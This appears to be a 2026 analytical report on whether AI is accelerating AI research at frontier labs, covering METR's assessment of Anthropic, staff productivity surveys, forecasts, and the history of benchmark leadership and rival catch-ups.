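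### When rivals get similar help

Suppose a firm's best model makes its researchers four times as productive as they would be without AI. That would strongly support the argument's first step, that better models raise research output. But if a rival's model makes its own researchers 3.8 times as productive, the first firm gains an advantage of only about 5%.

A trial that compares research done with AI to research done without it can measure the fourfold gain but cannot detect the 5% advantage. The NanoGPT runs allow a rough comparison between firms, though there was only one run per model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished half a percentage point apart, while their older models, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, made no real progress. In that test, a model's generation mattered more than which company built it. Models that firms keep internal could differ more.

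Even a clear difference between two firms' models would not show that the firm with the better model could keep its gain, widen its lead or win more customers.

### An experiment that would measure the loop

Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial that compares newer models with older ones, rather than AI with no AI. A developer could randomly assign successive generations of its models to research teams, give every team the same computing power and time, and let the teams choose their own problems. The developer would then test the teams' discoveries in a large training run and compare how much computing power they saved.

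Such a trial could supply the missing number in the threshold calculation. If the newer model scored five ECI points higher, the teams using it would have to produce about 2.2 times as much research as the other teams for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. The rough estimate based on staff surveys implies about 1.5 times. METR's second trial suggests that researchers might refuse the older model or secretly use the newer one. Teams might also share their discoveries, which would hide the difference between the groups. And if the trial ran long enough for major ideas to emerge, the models being tested could be obsolete before it ended.

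Using teams of only AI agents would make the test cheaper and easier to control, but it wouldn't measure how much models help people. A third group could use the best model that a rival sells. If its teams did almost as well as those with the developer's own newest model, owning that model would give the developer little advantage in research.

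## Company reports, staff surveys and expert forecasts

Instead of running such a trial, AI companies publish figures from their own records and ask their staff how much AI helps them. These figures are self-reported, and the companies decide what to count. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that no one systematically reports how much of AI research is done by AI, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea.

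### Code written and research led by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Several other frontier developers report that AI writes most of their new code.

Claude's share of the code can rise without engineers working any faster. If an engineer used to type a function in an hour and now spends an hour explaining it to Claude and checking the result, Claude's share rises from zero to 100% but the work takes just as long. Output per engineer is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

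Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer do that work, so the fixes didn't save it four years of labor.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eightfold code output implies about real productivity. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, then even if coding took no time, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now use more code per project or have moved to projects that need more of it. In either case, progress could have risen by far less than eightfold.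 The model is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of the work "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the two figures are comparable only if those models applied the same standard to both months.

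The rise is steep, but doing 26% of the work need not produce 26% of the progress. Even if Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest of the work, which the percentage doesn't capture.

Anthropic also looked at whether Claude is learning to choose what to do next. It took 129 research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, and showed various models the work up to that point. Another Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher suggested the better next step. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models'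 suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A researcher could use such a model to catch mistakes, but would do worse by letting it make every decision.

OpenAI has published similar kinds of figures. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as AI that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Runtime is an input to research, and an agent can run all day without finding anything. The share of research computing used for internal coding, which OpenAI reported in July had risen a hundredfold, is also an input.

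Success rates are better evidence. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's later update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

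The average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the others, an agent would complete all three unaided about 7% of the time. People also set the direction of the work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

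### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Several surveys have asked technical staff to put a number on AI's help, or uplift.

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI | About 4 times (median) |
| Anthropic staff in informal polls, a few months before October 2026 | Productivity with Claude Mythos 5 compared with no AI | About 6 times |
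| Anthropic staff in informal polls, October 2026 | Productivity with the best internal model compared with no AI | About 12 times |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, May 2026 | Gain from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times |
| OpenAI researchers, 2026 | What they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months | 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount (medians) |

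The figures of 6 and 12 come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Such answers are probably too high. To answer well, people have to imagine doing the same work without AI, which some haven't tried for months. Anthropic believes the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

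AI can also speed up a person's work more than it speeds up their company's. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work on a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other 40%, such as waiting for experiments. The project then takes 45% of its former time, so it moves about 2.2 times as fast. Someone who thinks only of the tasks they do with AI might honestly say that it makes them 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, both for this reason and because staff answered them with little effort.

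OpenAI's question is more revealing because researchers had to say what they would give up. Someone willing to lose 40% of the team to keep the agents must think that 60 people with agents do at least as much as 100 people without them, so each person is at least about 1.7 times as productive. Anyone who believed in a twelvefold gain should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team. The comparison is rough because three months is a short time, colleagues have knowledge that agents lack, and researchers who lost the best agents might still have older ones.

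### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on a company's overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

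METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

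According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

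This doubling and the straight line in Epoch's data can both be right. Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR tracked a single company and included three unreleased models that are better than anything the public has seen. A company that starts behind the frontier and catches up also improves faster than the frontier.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but couldn't explain why it has lasted. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast. The OpenAI researchers' answers imply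 the same figure, though both numbers are rough and come from different companies, so the match may be chance.

Most of this help comes from AI assisting people, but METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR warns that its estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate may soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

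Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

The assessment is also a rare check on a company's public claims. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development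 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a motive to describe its technology as fast-moving. But its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, by which point the company plans to have protected its models better against theft and to be monitoring its own development more closely. It therefore also had a reason to report a figure below that threshold.

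In a September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's central figures are consistent with this, because METR's doubling includes causes other than AI, and AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

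The loop is also about four to seven times too weak if the threshold calculation described earlier uses the uplift of 1.4 to 2 from METR's survey. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that the question needs better data.

In September, before METR released its findings, Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the change isn't visible in public models alone. Anthropic's released models can be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before, but that reading fails once the unreleased models are included. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, less than a year away.

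Mowshowitz is right that the new data make "no acceleration" hard to defend for Anthropic. They are weaker evidence against Naam's main claim, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research, and so can a single improvement in tools. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace without more staff or computers. METR's estimate can't show whether that is happening, because it compares one period with another and Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

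According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then found 1.9. The rise might suggest that the loop is strengthening, but METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models, so that increase doesn't show that the pace itself changed between the two estimates. OpenAI's success rates are a cleaner series, and they show agents getting better at research tasks, though not how much faster OpenAI's research goes as a result.

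### Forecasts

Forecasts about automated research differ in both the event they describe and the date they give for it. For a 2025 pilot study, METR asked the same question of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The other forecasts in the table come from people at AI companies.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | AI that does research at the level of an intern | By September 2026 |
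| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | AI that does more advanced research | By March 2028 |
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2026 | Full automation of improvements to xAI's models | Perhaps by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts in METR's pilot, 2025 | A threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029 | 20% (median) |
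| Superforecasters in METR's pilot, 2025 | A threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029 | 8% (median) |

Clark and the superforecasters disagree less than their forecasts of 60% and 8% suggest, because they were forecasting different things. An AI could build its successor without people and still progress at an ordinary pace, if experiments took as long as before. Progress could also triple while people stayed in charge. According to METR, Anthropic is already a good part of the way to a tripling with AI that mostly assists its staff. But METR measured one company's progress on well-specified tasks, which is easier to speed up than progress across the whole field.

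OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki forecast an AI "intern" for 2026, The Information reported at the time. The forecast came true by OpenAI's own measurements and definition. That definition requires the system to do well-defined tasks under human direction, so an "intern" can qualify even if it needs frequent help with tasks of four to eight hours. The 2028 target will be just as hard to judge unless OpenAI says in advance how much supervision it allows.

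METR found a larger speed-up than some people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, although the low end of its range, 1.3, matches the top of his forecast.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this and changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the industry is probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the work and people set the direction. But code review has already become a bottleneck there, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

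None of the forecasts in the table is about whether one company will pull away. Every event listed could happen at several companies in the same month. A forecast about a single winner would have to be about the gap between developers, for instance whether the second-best will be more than a year behind the best in 2029.

Company testimony contains some indirect evidence on whether a leading laboratory can extend its lead. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could add to one laboratory's lead. OpenAI's usage figures support this argument. By October, its median researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI pays only the cost of running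 its models, while a company that rents them pays the list price and must wait for their release. But this advantage is mainly over companies without a frontier model of their own.

Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report also bear on whether the company can keep its gains. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently believes that part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge rivals could use, and that secrecy can delay them.

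However, Anthropic doesn't write as though its position were secure. *When AI builds itself* warns that a pause by one laboratory would only change who the front-runner is, and that whoever kept going while others paused could inherit the lead. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, by contrast, predicted a lead that others couldn't catch. The newer document is also partly advocacy, because it argues that developers should slow down together.

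## Measured gaps between frontier models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4, released on March 14, 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI, which published this count in July 2026, found that no later model had led for even 100 days. The gap between the leader and its rivals has widened and narrowed more than once over these years, whereas one would expect it to have grown if being ahead helped a company get further ahead.

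### The record year by year

The table below shows how far each firm's best released model trailed the leader on five dates, in ECI points, based on scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The frontier has recently advanced about 14 points a year, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress.

| Date | Leader | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic, 5.1 behind | Mistral, 8.2 | 01.AI, 9.2 |
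| End of August 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 1.0 | Meta, 1.0 | Mistral, 2.5 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | Google, 7.5 | Anthropic, 8.4 | DeepSeek, 9.6 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Google, 2.0 | Anthropic, 5.1 | xAI, 8.2 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 0.8 | Moonshot, 5.2 | Google, 5.4 |

The scores for 2023 are rough. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores four points below the March version, a gap nearly as large as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. But nobody seriously disputes that GPT-4 was ahead that year.

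In late August 2024 five companies were within three points of each other, the closest grouping at any date in the table. OpenAI then released its first reasoning models. In September o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points, and in December o1 added another 6.0. At the end of the year, second-place Google was further behind OpenAI than Anthropic had been at the end of 2023. The leader would have appeared to be pulling away in December but not in August.

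Rivals built their own reasoning models in 2025, and Google passed o1 in March. In August, when David Sacks wrote that the leading models were clustering, xAI was about 3 points behind OpenAI's new GPT-5, Google 4, and Alibaba and Anthropic between 5 and 6. That put all four within five months of the leader. Sacks's description was fair, although the models were less tightly clustered than a year earlier.

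A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro were less than a point apart, and the best models from Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were 5 to 7.5 points behind. At the end of 2024, no rival had been that close to the leader.

The scores stop in mid-August 2026, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from three companies within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. Carbon ranked first on the Arena in the week to November 15, though Fable 5.2 had been out for less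 than a week and wasn't yet in the general top ten.

### Seventeen leading models, three leading firms

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since February 2024 and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Both figures are for individual models, so one of the 17 changes was OpenAI replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro, which scored 0.3 points higher. The lead passed from one firm to another fewer than 17 times.

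| Firm on top | From | Record holders | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
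| Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Still first in mid-August |

Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one firm to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI led on 662 of the 831 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, or 80%, while Anthropic led on 124 and Google on 45. The median spell for a firm was 78 days, but OpenAI's last three spells each lasted six or seven months.

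Leaving out OpenAI's Pro models changes some of the margins but not which firm led on any day. These models use more computing power on each answer, which might seem to give OpenAI an unfair advantage in this count.

This record is less competitive than "17 times" makes it sound, and it partly supports the view that a leader can stay in front. But OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival shrank from 7.5 points at the end of 2024 to 2.0 points at the end of 2025, and by summer 2026 OpenAI was slightly behind.

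Most of these margins are also too small to be sure of. Epoch AI gives each score a 90% interval, except for those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which it fixes at 130 and 150 to set the scale. In 15 of the 17 changes of leader, the intervals are too wide to distinguish the new leader's score from the old leader's. The exceptions are o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1's lead over o1-mini. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie, and Epoch AI thinks that counting only significant changes would moderately lengthen the spells in the lead. But claims about who was ahead in a particular month deserve little weight.

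The reported leader between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro changed over a few months in 2026, though neither model had changed much, if at all. ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken the lead by one point. A few weeks later, Epoch AI still treated GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader, by 0.3 points. In the September scores, Fable 5 was back in front by 0.8. The index recalculates every score when new benchmarks and models are added, which can change the leader when the gap is this small.

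A missing score can also change which model appears to lead. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* noted that Artificial Analysis had not yet finished testing Codex. Codex scores about a point higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI.

### How many months rivals needed

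The next table uses the same scores to measure the lead in time. It lists four OpenAI models that held the record score and how many months passed before each rival released a model that scored at least as high.

| Model to match | Anthropic | Google | Meta | First Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 5 | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
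| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Rivals took almost a year or more to match GPT-4. They have mostly taken three to eight months to match later leading models, with no clear trend. The lead therefore shrank sharply only once, between GPT-4 and o1, and appears to have stayed roughly steady since.

Small score differences can change individual entries by several months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 missed GPT-5's score by 0.03 points in November 2025, and counting it as a match would cut Anthropic's gap from six months to under four. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came within half a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after ten weeks, but Google didn't pass that score until August 2026. Meta's 16-month gap after o1 is real, since its best model in 2025 scored almost 10 points below o1.

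### What the Arena ratings add

The narrowing at the top looks steadier on the Arena. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives OpenAI's best model in early 2023 a rating of 1,322 and Google's 1,117. The top four models were about 97 points apart in the previous year's edition. In March 2026 the top four companies were 22 points apart, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481.

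The AI Index lists Alibaba and DeepSeek in the top tier, but Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek was 79 behind. Some accounts, including a summary by the United Nations University, mistakenly count both among the companies within 25 points, bringing the total to six.

The table below converts these and other Arena gaps into expected win rates.

| Comparison | Date | Gap in points | Expected win rate |
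|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google | Early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| First company over fourth | March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best US model over best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best US model over best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best US model over best Chinese model | November 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best closed model over best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed model over best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
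| Best closed model over best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |

The November figure comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By then Google led with 1,526, followed by Meta with 1,511 and Anthropic with 1,507. The next firm was at least 29 points behind Google, so the top four had spread out slightly since March. Meta's position is surprising because its best model was rated only 1,335 in March, when voters would have preferred Anthropic's about 72% of the time.

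News reports often give these gaps as percentages. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the American lead over China had collapsed to 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. The Arena scale, like the ECI, has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave every prediction about votes unchanged but turn the same 39 points into a lead of 8.4%. The article also lists the 2.7% alongside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on benchmarks in 2023, which are not comparable to it. A win rate of 56% is easier to interpret because it means that voters preferred the American model slightly more often than the Chinese one.

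### Level with America, or seven months behind

Stanford HAI concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model to lead the ECI in that time was American. That analysis ends in December 2025, but later scores are consistent with it. Chinese developers took five to eight months to match each record holder from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex.

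(The 14-month maximum is shorter than the 18 months in the table of lags, probably because of revisions to the index. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4, and on the newer scores it falls 1.6 points short.)

Both statements can be true because a lag of several months produces only a small difference in votes. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap of March 2026 equals about five months of progress. A person comparing two answers would barely notice the difference, but China would not match the best American model of March 2026 until late summer.

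The claim that the gap has closed rests largely on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 that came within five Arena points of o1. On the ECI, R1 was three points behind o1, and no Chinese model matched o1 until July 2025. The two measures differ more on R1 than on the general gap.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, followed a similar course. In August 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only seven points behind the best closed model on the Arena, but the gap widened again as closed reasoning models appeared. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B had matched GPT-4o ten weeks after GPT-4o's release. Later closed models stayed ahead of every open-weight model for longer, o1 for seven months and GPT-5 for about eight.

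Most of the strongest open-weight models since early 2025 have come from Chinese companies, so the same releases largely determine both lags, and the two findings are not independent. The reopened gap also counts against any claim of steady convergence, because in this case followers caught up with the frontier and then fell behind again.

### Why gaps can look smaller than they are

When models near a benchmark's maximum score, known as saturation, real differences between them look small. If one model answers 98% of a test correctly and another 99%, the gap is one point, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Errors in the tests make this worse by capping all good models at about the same score. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in each of nine widely used benchmarks.

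Saturation probably explains some of the smallest reported gaps between American and Chinese models. According to the AI Index, as reported by crypto.news, the American lead had shrunk by the end of 2024 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 1.6 on MATH (competition mathematics) and 3.7 on HumanEval (short programming tasks). On the ECI, which also draws on harder tests, the best Chinese model was 9.6 points behind o1 at that time.

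Test makers respond to saturation by replacing easy tests with harder ones. When Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in January 2026, the top score on its index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still finished close together, so saturation can't have been the only reason for their similar scores.

The ECI adjusts for each test's difficulty, but it needs hard tests to place the newest models, and it seems to be getting less precise. Its 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5.

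Companies can also train or select models to do well on a particular ranking. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to raise its Arena position and of training on test questions, which the company disputed. A study described by Stanford HAI found that companies gain an advantage when they can test several variants privately, and that extra data from Arena conversations improves results on tests built from the Arena. Such tuning makes the gap between leader and follower look smaller than it is if the follower does more of it, and larger if the leader does. There is no good public measure of how much each company tunes.

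On many requests, Arena voters can no longer tell a good model from a better one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher on the ECI, which equals about six months of progress at the frontier. In November their Arena ratings were 1,503 and 1,504, which implies that voters were split almost evenly between them. The top Arena rating rose by only about 3 points a month between March and November, less than half its earlier pace, while the ECI frontier showed no such slowdown up to the summer.

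Leading models differ more on harder requests. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in mid-October the first and tenth models were 22 points apart on the Arena's coding board and 139 points apart on its board for front-end development, where models build web pages. At those gaps, the leader should win about 53% of votes against the tenth model in coding and 69% in front-end development. The comparison is loose because the boards cover different sets of models, but it suggests that the near-tie on general requests is due as much to the requests being easy as to the models being similar.

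Finally, nearly all of these scores describe released models. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded that Claude Mythos Preview ranked first on Anthropic's own version of the ECI in April 2026, with a score of 159.2. Only selected partners could use the model then, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the public record, OpenAI led throughout that spring, and Anthropic overtook it only in June. The two versions of the index use different scales, so the size of any hidden lead is unclear. Anthropic again had stronger unreleased models when METR assessed it in October.

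A model with restricted access isn't always a stronger one. TecAdmin notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic limits it to verified organisations because people could misuse it in cybersecurity and biology.

Unreleased models hide part of the lead only if the leader waits longer than its rivals to release. If every company held its best model back for three months, the public gaps would match the private ones. But if the leader waited four months and a rival only one, a true gap of four months would look like one month. Companies don't publish how long they wait, and the delay may well vary between models.

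## How followers have caught up, and where they have not

How rivals matched GPT-4 and later leading models matters for the third step of the argument, that a firm keeps the gain from its own model. A follower will struggle to keep up with a richer leader if it has to repeat all of the leader's work at the same cost, but not if it can get much of the result cheaply.

### Three catch-ups

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, design and training data secret. Anthropic passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, released on March 4, 2024, and Google did so about two months later. Both companies already had relevant experience, since Google's researchers had invented the transformer and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

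Followers don't seem to have found a cheap way to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 computing operations. Its more speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is 2.7 × 10^25, or about 1.3 times as many. Anthropic still had to pay for training on that scale, even though GPT-4 had already shown that it was worthwhile.

The next case of catching up was faster and cheaper. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, but hid its full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. R1 scores about three ECI points above o1-mini, which came out alongside o1-preview, and about three below the full o1 from December. DeepSeek had therefore caught up with OpenAI's September release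 in four months, but not with OpenAI's newest model.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little computing power for the later training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that commentators attributed R1's low cost to its design, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and clever engineering under American chip export controls. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

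DeepSeek learned from OpenAI at least that this kind of training worked, and OpenAI suspects it learned much more. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. In February 2026 OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had used disguised connections to collect its models' outputs. Even if this is true, copied reasoning could have given DeepSeek only a head start, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

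The third catch-up was in front-end coding alone. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It debuted in first place on the Arena's front-end coding leaderboard with 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Notebookcheck reported. Its predecessor had ranked 18th. A 48-point lead means voters should prefer K3's web pages to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. David Sacks, who a year earlier had welcomed the clustering of leading models, called the result "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

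Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In August the model was 5.2 points behind Fable 5 on the ECI, equivalent to between four and five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

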